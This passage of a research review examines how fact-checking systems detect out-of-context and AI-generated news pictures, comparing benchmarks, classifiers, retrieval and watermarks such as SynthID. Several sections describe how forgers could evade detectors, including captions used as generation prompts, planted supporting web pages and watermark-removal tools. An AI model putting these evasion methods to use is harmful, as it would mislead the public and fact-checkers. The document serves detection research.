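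Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that the true pairs come from four of the best-known news organisations in the English-speaking world, so a search often returns the article that the pair came from. The retrieved caption is then almost identical to the one being tested, which is not the case for a false pair. A detector can therefore score well by accepting captions that resemble the retrieved text and rejecting the rest, without checking whether anything in them is false.

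Abdelnabi and colleagues anticipated this. For true pairs, they removed retrieved items that matched the original and came from the same website. Accuracy in the version they were testing fell from 84.2% to 80.3%, and they recovered the loss with other improvements. But their filter does not remove copies on other websites, and news photographs often appear on many.

The shortcut fails when a false caption resembles the true one. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that performance dropped on real photographs whose captions gave a false name, date or place. The flood picture with the right town and the wrong year is one example, as are many of the old photographs people post as current news.

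Another weakness is that researchers usually train and test a detector on news from the same outlets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training*, separated the four outlets in NewsCLIPpings. They trained a detector with labelled pairs from the two American outlets and tested it on the two British ones, then did the reverse. The detector uses no web evidence. It looks for features of mismatched pairs that do not depend on the outlet. For comparison, they also trained it with labels from all four:

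| Outlet in the test | Labels from the other country's outlets | Labels from all four outlets |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 72.3% | 74.9% |
| *Guardian* | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| *Washington Post* | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| *USA Today* | 82.0% | 84.5% |

Accuracy was only about two points lower on unfamiliar outlets, while the gap between the easiest and hardest outlets was about ten. But the detector's training had included unlabeled pairs from the new outlets, and it kept adjusting during the test by treating its most confident verdicts as correct. Without that adjustment, accuracy on the BBC fell to 69.3%. All four outlets also publish edited captions in standard English. A sarcastic post with a screenshot is much further from the training data than the BBC is from *USA Today*, and the experiment did not measure accuracy on such posts.

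*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) describes a more recent detector that can abstain from giving a verdict. It is trained to estimate separately whether the caption is false and whether the retrieved evidence is enough to decide. It gives a verdict only if the evidence passes a threshold and the verdict is not too uncertain. If the search for the flood picture returned only the insurer's page, the detector should abstain, since nothing would connect the picture with either town.

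Ni tested this on 600 posts, removing some of the evidence or adding misleading pages to produce 5,400 cases in all. When the system answered only the 80% of cases rated most ready to decide, 8.5% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 13.8% when it abstained based on verdict confidence alone. Judging whether evidence is "enough" is uncertain, since the two people who labelled the training cases agreed only 82% of the time.

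SAFE-MR's results also illustrate how much artificial pairs differ from real ones. It scored 91.2 out of 100 on NewsCLIPpings, using a measure that averages performance over the two verdicts. It scored only 75.8 on VERITE, a set of 1,000 annotated examples that includes the harder kind of false caption.

### Five assumptions

**Detectors typically assume that the picture is a real photograph.** Aneja and colleagues say that they did not consider "digitally-altered/fake images". In NewsCLIPpings, the pictures in both the true and the false pairs come from the same four news organisations. The two labels therefore don't differ in whether a camera took the picture, so a detector trained on them can't learn that distinction. *NepOOC-M* goes further and defines the task as involving an authentic image. Some newer test sets are broader, and XFacta, which Ni also used, includes manipulated pictures.

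**Detectors typically assume that the picture has a true caption.** Every photograph in a NewsCLIPpings false pair had a correct caption before the software separated them. SNIFFER was trained on explanations that GPT-4 wrote by comparing that caption with the false one. According to *MultiCaption* (2026), work on this task typically assumes that the original caption is available, although another line of research does without it. SNIFFER's standard answer names an element of the caption and gives the correct value from the picture, but a picture of a flood that never happened has no correct place or date.

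**A search engine has indexed that caption.** The retrieval step depends on this assumption. If the index lacked the regional newspaper's page, Abdelnabi and colleagues' network would have no caption from 2019 to compare with the post. Shalabi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Text Out-Of-Context Detection Using Synthetic Multimodal Misinformation*, object that reliable pages about fresh news may not exist yet, which is when people most need a verdict. Even when the page exists, the program may take the wrong text from it. Moholdt and colleagues describe a system that looked online for a third caption and sometimes picked up the caption of a different picture in the same article.

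**Detectors assume that the retrieved pages are honest and independent of each other.** The false pairs in NewsCLIPpings are artificial, so nobody had spread them on the web before Abdelnabi and colleagues collected their evidence. A search for one of those photographs would normally find the true story and no page repeating the false one. Real searches, by contrast, often return pages that repeat the false claim, as they did in the audit by Lin and colleagues. Abdelnabi and colleagues say they did not observe contradictory evidence in their data and left the problem for later.

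The weighting formula shows what could go wrong. Suppose five websites copy the false Melbridge caption, and each copy has a match score of 3 because it repeats the post's own words. The weight of the newspaper caption falls from 0.67 to

$$\frac{e^2}{5e^3+e^2+e^1+e^0}\approx0.07$$

The five copies together get 0.90, although they contain no more information than one. The network also uses each item's source website, which might reduce the damage, but it cannot detect that five pages share a source. In newer work, *XFacta* (2025) reports that false pages from unreliable sites mislead language models even in easy cases and that filtering out those sites helps, while SAFE-MR treats near-identical reports as one source.

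**The detectors are designed as if a mismatch with the caption were the only possible fault.** NewsCLIPpings gives each pair one of two labels. A pair is "pristine" if the photograph and caption were published together, and the detectors learn to predict this label. If someone generated a picture of firefighters in a boat on a Melbridge street and posted it during the real flood of February 2026, the picture would fit the caption, the retrieved photographs could look much like it, and there might be no older caption to contradict it. A detector working as intended could therefore call the pair pristine.

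## Where do out-of-context detectors fail on generated images?

Most image generators are designed to take a written description and produce an image that matches it. If a forger uses the caption as the prompt, as someone might for the invented picture of firefighters in Melbridge, a detector that compares the image with its caption won't find a mismatch.

### A picture made to fit its caption

Many detectors use an image-text similarity score, often from CLIP. CLIP converts the picture and the caption into two lists of numbers, *v* and *t*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

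$$s=\frac{v\cdot t}{|v|\,|t|}$$

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning. This invented example uses lists of three numbers, which stand for a rescue, flood water and a town street. The Melbridge caption's list is (2, 2, 1).

| Picture | Numbers | Similarity to the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph of a street parade | (0, 0, 2) | 0.33 |
| Real photograph of the flood, mostly shopfronts | (1, 2, 2) | 0.89 |
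| Generated, first attempt: flooded street, no people | (0, 2, 1) | 0.75 |
| Generated, second attempt: boat rescue on open water | (2, 2, 0) | 0.94 |
| Generated, third attempt: boat rescue on a flooded street | (2, 2, 1) | 1.00 |

A threshold of 0.6 flags only the parade image. The score rises as the forger improves the picture, and the last two attempts score higher than the real photograph because a photographer can only record what is in front of the camera. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would flag the real photograph of the flood but still pass those two fakes.

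Some detectors rely on this score explicitly. *Unleashing the Potential of Consistency Learning* (2025) describes one that decides which words of a caption are forged by how well they match the picture. *CIEC* (2026) adds a training penalty unless picture and text match more closely in genuine pairs than in pairs with altered text, by a set margin, but it leaves forged pictures out of that step. Both rules make sense for a real photograph with an altered caption. Shen and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Artificial Misalignment*, object that existing test sets use artificial mismatches between picture and text, which make fakes easy to spot, while real attackers usually keep the two consistent.

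Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024), in *MiRAGeNews*, built a test from pictures that match their captions by design. They asked GPT-4 to turn real *New York Times* captions into fictional, misleading ones that kept all the names. Midjourney then made a picture from each one. For a harder test, they repeated the process with captions from the BBC and CNN and two other generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL.

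Among other detectors, "MiRAGeNews" tested HAMMER, which looks for inconsistencies between picture and text, both as published and after training it on the paper's own data. The paper's own detector, MiRAGe, averages the verdicts of two classifiers, one for the picture and one for the caption, and never compares the picture with the caption.

| Detector | *New York Times* and Midjourney: real pairs accepted | Fakes caught | Other outlets and generators: real pairs accepted | Fakes caught |
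|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMMER, as published | 70.0% | 8.0% | 79.4% | 17.7% |
| HAMMER, retrained | 99.6% | 99.2% | 93.8% | 70.8% |
| MiRAGe | 98.4% | 98.4% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o, no training for the task | 100.0% | 3.6% | 100.0% | 58.0% |

As published, HAMMER flagged 30% of the real *New York Times* pairs and only 8% of the fakes, so a flag was a sign that the pair was real. Agreement between picture and caption may not be the only cause of this result, since HAMMER's developers designed it to detect small local edits and did not train it on wholly generated pictures like these.

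Retraining HAMMER fixed most of the problem, but probably didn't make it better at checking whether a picture matches its caption. A classifier given only the captions got 83.2% of the *New York Times* pairs right, and one given only the pictures got 98.0%. A detector can therefore identify fakes from either GPT-4's wording or Midjourney's pictures alone. On the unfamiliar sources, MiRAGe, which doesn't check whether the picture and caption match, was slightly more accurate overall than the retrained HAMMER (83.7% against 82.3%).

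The generators are now old, but researchers still use the pairs. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) includes them among its three test sets.

Adding a web search is of limited help. GPT-4 kept the names from each real caption, so a search for a fictional caption would return genuine pages about the same people and places but none about the invented event. A detector that treated this lack of support as a sign of falsehood would also reject a witness's new photograph of an event that nobody has reported yet.

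### One wrong detail in a true story

A forger can also start from a real event and get a detail wrong. In *MIC*, Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can detect such errors. Their benchmark, MIC-Bench, pairs each of 4,406 *New York Times* captions with its original photograph and with a copy in which OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 changed a single element.

The changes cover nine types of detail, including flags, clothing, street signs, buildings and vegetation. In one edited picture, Nigeria's president Muhammadu Buhari votes in his home town wearing a Ghanaian kente robe instead of his light blue one. In another, a poster for the 2014 World Cup hangs on Broadway in 1951. Two people checked every test picture for realism and confirmed that the detail was wrong, which left 1,401 captions for testing.

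Zeng and colleagues scored twelve models with macro-F1, which averages performance over the two verdicts, "consistent" and "inconsistent". Random guessing would score about 50. They also trained their own model, MIC, and split the test by whether the inserted details had appeared in its training data.

| Model | Type | Details seen in MIC's training | New details |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Similarity score | 39.9 | 40.7 |
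| SNIFFER | Out-of-context detector | 46.7 | 44.1 |
| MiRAGe, picture part only | Pixel classifier | 53.1 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General model | 53.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | General model | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| MIC | Trained for this task | 94.9 | 90.3 |

The other six, all general models, scored between 39 and 60.

SNIFFER did worse than guessing. It was trained to find captions that name the wrong person, place or event, and here the caption is right about all of them. CLIP flagged 95.1% of the edited pictures, but only 50.9% of its flags were correct, so it also flagged about 92% of the real photographs. This is partly because Zeng and colleagues set the threshold to maximise F1 for inconsistent pairs, which favours flagging nearly everything when the signal is weak. CLIP's scores did contain some information, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 64.9%, compared with 50%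 for guessing. But the edited picture still shows a robe, so changing a kente robe barely affects how well the whole picture matches a sentence about a president voting.

MIC is a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with two rounds of extra training. The first used worked examples, and the second rewarded the model for the right verdict, the right type of error, and descriptions and explanations close to the reference answers. MIC named the type of error correctly for 89.8% of the edited pictures with familiar details and 78.7% of those with new ones. GPT-5.4-mini did so for about 12% of each.

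MIC could have scored well on this test by recognising AI editing, because every inconsistent picture had been through a generator and no consistent picture had. To check, Zeng and colleagues used another generator, FLUX.2, to make both a consistent and an inconsistent picture for each of 200 captions. The consistent pictures had a harmless addition, such as a yellow taxi in New York. MIC scored 84.9, so it was mostly not relying on signs of AI editing. The drop from the original test could come from losing those signs, from the unfamiliar generator, or from both.

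In this control test, MIC is supposed to call an AI-generated picture "consistent" if every detail fits the caption. That verdict therefore means only that the picture fits its caption, and a forgery with the right flags, clothes and signs would pass.

### Forged documents and screenshots

Some fakes need no caption because the false claim is written in the picture. An out-of-context detector could compare a forged school notice with the text of the post above it, but the two will match if the post repeats the notice.

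Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SYNCRED-BENCH*, call the persuasive power of such pictures "synthetic credibility". They used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 fakes with false claims in English or Chinese, 100 in each of six forms: news layouts, official notices, app and web pages, records such as receipts and certificates, charts and dashboards, and exam or admission papers. Many also imitate traces of copying, such as scanner shadows, cropped edges or glare on a photographed screen. The benchmark also includes 450 real images of the same kinds to measure false alarms.

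The benchmark tests whether models can identify AI-generated images, not whether they can judge if an image's claim is true. Yang and colleagues tested 15 general models and six dedicated detectors. To compare them fairly, they also measured how many fakes each could catch while flagging at most 5% of real images.

| System | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | Fakes caught at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
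| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.3% | 2.2% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 86.3% | 79.6% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 15 general models | 31.2% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Hive, a commercial detector | 75.2% | 0.9% | 75.2% |
| Average of three commercial detectors, including Hive | 61.2% | 4.4% | 57.6% |
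| Average of three open-source detectors | 35.4% | 33.3% | 2.9% |

Twenty students also judged a sample of 200 images, with five students per image. By majority vote, they caught 63% of the fakes but flagged 27% of the real images as fake.

When a model wrongly accepted a fake, its explanation often cited features that GPT Image 2 had imitated. About 66% of these explanations mentioned an orderly layout or template, and 61% mentioned the conventions of an app or screenshot. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. Comparing image styles gives stronger evidence. Making the fake look like a photograph of a screen cut the closed-source models' detection rate by 11.1 percentage points compared with a clean image, and making it look cropped cut the rate by 10.3 points. Signs of copying do not always help the forger, however, since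 fax noise raised the rate by 9.4 points.

All the fakes come from one generator, and newer models have replaced those in the table, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. The lack of an independent caption is a more lasting problem for out-of-context detection.

### When the web evidence is generated

Detectors that search the web are also vulnerable because a forger can publish supporting pages as well as the picture. Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on detection in *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection*. They used real photographs, half of them with false captions in the main test, and only the added evidence was AI-generated.

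For each retrieved text, GPT-4 used the caption under test to write another text that, at random, either described the caption's main person or thing or argued for or against the caption. For each retrieved picture, Stable Diffusion made a variation of the photograph under test. This roughly doubled the evidence. Yan and colleagues then ran four detectors: the Consistency-Checking Network of Abdelnabi and colleagues, SNIFFER, GPT-4o, and RED-DOT, which first filters evidence for relevance.

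| Detector | Test set | Accuracy with clean evidence | With generated text and pictures added | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency-Checking Network | NewsCLIPpings | 84.3% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| RED-DOT | NewsCLIPpings | 85.0% | 73.8% | 84.7% |
| SNIFFER | NewsCLIPpings | 88.9% | 76.4% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | NewsCLIPpings | 87.3% | 77.7% | 88.0% |
| Consistency-Checking Network | VERITE | 67.3% | 55.9% | 65.5% |
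| RED-DOT | VERITE | 64.3% | 48.8% | 63.2% |
| SNIFFER | VERITE | 73.7% | 59.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | VERITE | 77.5% | 64.3% | 75.4% |

Every detector lost between 9 and 16 points. Generated text lowered scores more than generated pictures did. On NewsCLIPpings, SNIFFER lost 10.3 points with generated text and 6.6 with generated pictures. Even when only a quarter of the evidence was generated, SNIFFER lost 7.6 points.

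This happened with the photograph of Tim Henman that had a caption about Nick Clegg. According to the generated texts, Clegg had campaigned in Oldham, the town named in the caption. SNIFFER still identified Henman in the photograph, but it now classified the picture as matching the caption.

The experiment may overstate the real danger, because Yan and colleagues inserted the generated items directly, without testing whether a search engine would return them, and made them half of all the evidence, which is a large share. It may also understate the danger, because some of the texts argued against the caption, and a forger would publish only supporting ones.

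Neither of the two remedies required retraining the detectors. The first changes how the detector ranks the evidence. Ranking texts by similarity to the caption favours GPT-4's texts, because it wrote them from the caption. Yan and colleagues instead ranked texts by similarity to the photograph, and pictures by similarity to the caption. This raised the share of cases in which the top text was clean from 61.5% to 72.8%. The second remedy checks whether the text most similar to the caption also fits the photograph. For example, a text about Clegg does not fit a photograph of Henman, whether a person or GPT-4 wrote it.

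Simpler defences helped SNIFFER less. A warning in its instructions that some evidence might be false regained only 3.1 points on NewsCLIPpings. Restricting the evidence to the million most popular websites lowered its score by another 2.7 points, because popularity is a poor measure of reliability. The list includes social networks and forums where anyone can post, and leaves out small local newspapers.

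Both successful remedies use the photograph as a reference, which works because the photograph shows something other than what the caption claims. An obvious move for a forger is to generate the picture from the caption as well. The false texts will then fit the picture too, and ranking by similarity to the picture could move them up the list. Yan and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Do search engines favour generated pictures?

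Evidence pollution matters more if search systems rank generated material above real material. In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested this for searches that use text to find pictures, the kind a detector uses to find other pictures of the event in a caption.

They took two collections of captioned photographs and made a generated counterpart for each photograph. GPT-3.5 merged the photograph's five captions into one description, Stable Diffusion XL made several pictures from it, and the researchers kept the one most similar to the photograph. They then put the photographs and their counterparts into one collection and searched it with the captions. These are the shares of searches on the first collection, Flickr30k, in which the matching photograph or its counterpart came first:

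| Retrieval model | Real photograph first | Generated counterpart first |
|---|---|---|
| BEIT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| ViLT | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| VSE | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| NAAF | 21.9% | 27.8% |
| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% |

Five of the six models favoured the generated picture, four of them by 4 to 6 points and FLAVA by far more. People, however, found the real photograph more relevant to the caption in 46% of cases and the generated one in only 14%. Xu and colleagues conclude that generated pictures carry some hidden regularity that inflates the models' relevance scores. The bias grew when they trained a model on generated pictures, and a company that trains on the current web would find such pictures hard to avoid. Extra training could, however, remove or even reverse the bias.

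*Generative Ghost* (2025) found a similar preference in video search. These are research models, though, and Google or Bing, which also rank pages on many other signals, may behave differently. The evidence from live search engines is anecdotal. PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren’t Happy* (2024) reports a user's screenshot in which only four of fifteen results for "baby peacock" were real. 404 Media's *Google Serves AI Slop as Top Result* describes a search for the painter Hieronymus Bosch whose top result was an AI-generated version of *The Garden of Earthly Delights*. Neither example demonstrates a bias, because generated pictures can also reach the top when there are many of them or when the page around them ranks well.

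*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the pages that AI search engines cite in their answers. Of the 6,258 websites cited, 28.0% had at least one page labelled as AI-generated. The figure is a share of websites, not of citations, and an AI-written page is not necessarily false. But a detector that uses unfiltered search results will process generated text fairly often.

### Which failures could better retrieval repair?

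Some of these failures come mainly from not finding or selecting the right page. Yan and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy for most detectors by selecting evidence differently. The preference for generated pictures also looks fixable, since Xu and colleagues were able to remove it through training.

Better retrieval should also help with the errors in MIC-Bench. MIC relies on what its underlying model learned in training, and it did less well at explaining errors in pictures of 25 events from 2026. Zeng and colleagues examined 30 of its mistakes and found that it had missed a cultural detail in 11 and attributed a detail to the wrong country or brand in nine. They propose adding a search for background facts. Other photographs of Buhari at the polling station, for example, would show the blue robe.

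Similarly, a checker can look for the original of a forged public notice on the website of the school or ministry that supposedly issued it. But a forged bank statement or private chat has no public original for a search to find.

The hardest case for an out-of-context detector is a new AI-generated picture with a true caption. If every visible detail is right, a search returns the same pages for it as for a witness's new photograph with the same caption, and finds no earlier copy of either. Improving the search index or ranking therefore can't help the detector tell the two apart. It would need evidence from the picture file or information about who made the picture.

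This case is not just theoretical, since the pictures that British newspapers published after the Afghan earthquake accompanied reports of a real disaster.

### False captions that detectors can still catch

An out-of-context detector can still be useful when a picture is AI-generated, because a caption can be false regardless of how the picture was made. If someone reuses the generated picture of Melbridge with a caption about a flood in another town, the search may find the older post. The town names in the two posts then conflict, as they would for a recycled photograph, and the detector can flag the new caption.

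The explanation may be wrong, though. SNIFFER is designed to correct the captions it rejects, and it could identify the place in the picture as Melbridge when the picture shows no real place. An editor would be right to reject the second caption but might then publish the picture with the first.

A detector can also catch a fabrication that contradicts a well-documented event. For example, soon after the false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, a search for the caption would have returned the fire department's denial.

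Other captions are harder to contradict. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI-generated picture posted as an ancient stone in Antarctica, with the remark that nobody was talking about it. The remark gives readers an excuse for the lack of evidence, so a search that found nothing would not discredit the post. There is no real event to look up, so a detector would need general knowledge about Antarctica to reject the false claim.

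Knowing that the picture is generated would not settle that case either. Skoularikis and colleagues collected 9,576 posts with mostly AI-generated pictures, divided equally among humour or satire, art, and misinformation. Their best model put 71.6% of the posts in the right category, compared with 33% for guessing. Models given both the picture and the text did better than models given only one, so the caption still matters once the picture's origin is known.

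Sometimes the generator makes a mistake that contradicts the caption. Zeng and colleagues searched MiRAGeNews for such cases and found pictures with the wrong national flag, a police uniform from another country, or a public figure with someone else's face. Without further training, MIC scored about 95 on 50 of these and 50 real pairs. But they had chosen the 50 fakes because each contained a visible error, so the score does not show how often generated pictures contain one. In this test, too, all the inconsistent pictures were generated and all the consistent ones were real, so traces of the generator may have helped MIC tell them apart.

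## What can watermarks, classifiers and generator records show that search cannot?

When a search finds nothing, evidence about a picture's origin has to come from the pixels, from a signal or record that the generator added, or from the company that runs the generator. This evidence can show where the picture came from, but not whether it is being used out of context.

| Evidence | What a positive result means | What a negative result means |
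|---|---|---|
| Pixel classifier | The picture resembles the generated pictures in the training data | The resemblance is too weak, perhaps because the generator is new or the copy is poor |
| Watermark | A participating company's tool made or edited the picture | The detector found no mark that it can read |
| Content Credentials | The signer stated how the file was made, and the picture has not changed since | The file has no record, perhaps because a website removed it |
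| Generator's own records | The company's generator produced this picture or a very similar one | That company has no matching record |

### What pixel classifiers learn

Developers make a pixel classifier by training a neural network on pictures labelled "real" or "AI-generated". The network can use any difference between the two groups, including those people cannot see. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, explain that generators leave "fingerprints", faint regularities that become visible when researchers average the frequency spectra of many pictures from the same generator. A frequency spectrum records the strength of each coarse or fine wave pattern in a picture.

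*Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Imanpour and colleagues, 2026) describes other traces. A diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step, reconstructs its own pictures more accurately than it reconstructs photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests a generated picture. Another method examines simple areas, such as a clear sky, where generators fail to imitate camera sensor noise.

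Much of this evidence is in the fine detail, which compression and resizing damage. A perceptual hash discards fine detail on purpose, so a search may still match a copy that is too degraded for a classifier. Rawad Baroud, chief executive of the detection company ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard that resizing and compression can also make detectors wrongly flag real pictures as AI-generated, as can unusual lighting, high contrast and blur. News photographs from war zones often have several of these.

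Some classifiers start from CLIP's description of a picture instead, and they hold up better under compression. To find out what affects these classifiers' scores, Willi and colleagues paired real photographs with generated counterparts and compared the scores with how well phrases about photographic style fitted each picture. The classifiers tended to rate clean, carefully composed and technically polished pictures as more likely to be AI-generated, and messier ones as less likely. The candid, blurred style specified in the prompt for the Zaldy Co pictures might therefore lower a classifier's score as well as fool people.

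These associations differed strongly between training sets, which helps explain why classifiers do badly on unfamiliar generators. Willi and colleagues measured performance with mean average precision, which is 1 if a classifier ranks every generated picture above every real one and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random. The CLIP-based classifiers trained on pictures from diffusion models scored 0.92 on pictures from the same models. On a collection made mostly by GANs, an older kind of generator, classifiers trained on GAN pictures scored 0.96, but those trained on diffusion pictures scored 0.42, worse than random.

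### Tests on newer pictures

OpenAI released GPT-Image-2 on 21 April 2026. Within about a week, Ali collected 2,000 of its pictures for the test that used old Flickr photographs as its control group. The three open-source classifiers in the test were older than the generator. The fourth classifier, Hive's commercial service, limited the number of queries, so it classified only 200 pictures of each kind.

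| Classifier | Generated pictures flagged | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 classifier | 85.0% | 16.8% |
| SigLIP2 and DINOv2 ensemble | 79.1% | 5.5% |
| Community Forensics | 7.5% | 0.05% |
| Hive | 84.0% | 0.0% |

Community Forensics had the broadest training of the open-source classifiers, with 2.7 million pictures from 4,803 generators, yet it missed more than nine in ten of the new pictures. Its scores separated generated pictures from photographs, but most of the generated ones fell below the threshold for a flag. Lowering the threshold would help, but choosing a new one requires a set of pictures known to come from the new generator, which few checkers will have in the first days after a release.

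Hive probably did better because its developers had already added GPT-Image-2 to its training. It identified that generator as the most likely source for 117 of the 168 pictures it flagged. Hive raised no false alarms on the 200 photographs, but with so small a sample its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.83%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which photographs are tested. The ensemble's rate was 11% on the 200 photographs that Hive judged, twice its rate on the full set. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, so those 200 photographs were probably harder to classify than the rest.

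The Counter Turing Test was a contest for AI-image detectors at a workshop in March 2025. The organisers used captions from a collection of real photographs as prompts for five generators, including Midjourney 6 and DALL-E 3, and kept 45,000 pictures for the final test. The best of the ten teams that submitted results scored 0.83 out of 1 for telling generated pictures from real ones. The organisers' simple baseline, which classified frequency spectra, scored 0.80.

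Roy and colleagues call this high accuracy, but a program that labelled every picture AI-generated would have scored about 0.76 if the test had five generated pictures for every photograph, as its design suggests. The teams' best score for naming the generator was 0.50, compared with about 0.2 for guessing among the five. The fingerprints therefore contain some information about the source, but too little for a checker to rely on.

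### What a flag is worth

The meaning of a flag depends partly on how common generated pictures are among those the checker tests. In the invented example of a desk that receives 1,000 pictures, the search found no earlier copy for 575 of them, of which 190 were generated and 385 were photographs. A classifier can help to separate the two. At the ensemble's overall rates in Ali's test, with *G* for a generated picture and *F* for a flag, the result would be

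$$P(G\mid F)=\frac{0.791\times190}{0.791\times190+0.055\times385}\approx\frac{150}{150+21}\approx0.88$$

A flag raises the probability that a picture is generated from 33% to 88%. Among the pictures without a flag, 40 are generated and 364 are photographs, so the probability falls to about 10%.

If Deutsche Welle ran the same classifier on the 140,000 agency pictures it receives each day, and 1% of them were generated, the classifier would flag about 1,100 of the 1,400 generated pictures. It would also flag about 7,600 photographs, so only 13% of its flags would be correct.

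Both calculations use an error rate from photographs that are at least twelve years old. If the false-alarm rate were 13.33%, as in NewsGuard's audit with war photographs, a picture flagged at the fact-checking desk would have a 75% probability of being AI-generated, instead of 88%. That rate is an average over very different products. According to IDMO's *Audit*, three of the five tools frequently misidentified real pictures as AI-generated.

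### How a watermark works

A watermark detector looks for a signal that the generator added deliberately, so it does not have to guess from traces the generator left by accident. A textbook scheme, much simpler than any commercial one, shows how software can read an invisible mark.

Take a grey picture with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness. A secret pattern *w* assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel at random, and the generator makes each pixel one level brighter or darker accordingly. To read the mark, the detector takes each pixel's brightness *x*, subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies by the pattern and averages the results:

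$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x})$$

In a picture without the mark, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, *s* will typically differ from zero by about 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05, by chance. In a marked picture, *s* is close to 1, 20 times as large. Compression may destroy most of the individual changes, but even if it reduced *s* to 0.3, *s* would still be six times the typical noise.

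Someone has to set a threshold for *s*, and a lower one catches more damaged marks but causes more false alarms. Ali notes that Google evaluated a version of its SynthID watermark at a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In the textbook scheme, a threshold of about 0.155 would give that rate.

SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. Google DeepMind announced it in August 2023 for a limited group of customers, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The mark is in the pixels, not in a separate part of the file, so it can survive a screenshot, which creates a new file.

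Google's detector can also highlight the parts of a picture that are more likely to contain the watermark, according to the company's *SynthID Detector*. This could help locate AI edits in a photograph. But if the editing tool redraws the whole picture to make a small change, the watermark may be everywhere.

### Which pictures carry the mark

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public on 7 October 2026. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the website reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". Until then, the public had to use Gemini, which recognised only Google's marks, and OpenAI's website, which recognised only OpenAI's, so a negative result might have meant only that the checker had used the wrong tool.

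A readable watermark identifies the company whose tool made a picture much more reliably than a classifier does. In September 2026, for example, a picture circulated of Shabana Mahmood, the British home secretary, wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) attributes the picture to OpenAI's tools on the basis of its SynthID watermark.

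A missing SynthID watermark is not evidence that a picture came from a camera. The picture's generator may not have used SynthID when the picture was made, either because its maker does not use it at all or had not yet adopted it, and later editing may have damaged the mark. 中央社's *Google開放AI浮水印偵測 查不到就是真照片？* (2026), a press article from Taiwan, reports Google's claim that it has marked more than 180 billion pictures and videos. That total does not show what share of all generated pictures carries a mark.

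Ali's test covered the period when OpenAI adopted the watermark. OpenAI's tool found no mark in any of the 145 GPT-Image-2 pictures posted between 21 and 24 April 2026. It found one in 36 of the 55 posted from 25 to 28 April, almost a month before OpenAI announced the change. Some of the other 19 may have been made before OpenAI adopted the watermark and posted later, and some posters may have named the wrong generator. The tool found no marks in the 200 real photographs.

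A negative result from a watermark detector is stronger evidence when more generated pictures carry a readable mark. Suppose the detector wrongly finds a mark in 0.1% of photographs, and 65% of the generated pictures sent to the fact-checking desk carry a readable one. After a reverse image search finds nothing, a positive result would raise the probability that the picture is generated from 33% to 99.7%, and a negative result would lower it to 15%. If only 25% of the generated pictures carried a readable mark, a positive result would still raise the probability above 99%, but a negative result would lower it only to 27%.

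Watermarks are probably less common in pictures meant to deceive, because a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add one. People have also built tools that they say remove SynthID watermarks, according to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication.

### The McConnell hospital picture

In early July 2026, a picture spread on Reddit and X that showed Senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. His office had not yet released the genuine photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture. People had shared it as screenshots, which would have removed any metadata, but the watermark survived, according to TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

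The watermark was evidence that someone had used Google's AI, which a reverse image search with no matches could not have provided. Checking for a watermark was less useful for the genuine photograph, because finding none could not show that it was real.

### When the detector's answer is wrong

On 22 January 2026, the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a photograph of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. Reporters from The Intercept followed Google's instructions and asked Gemini to check the White House version for SynthID.

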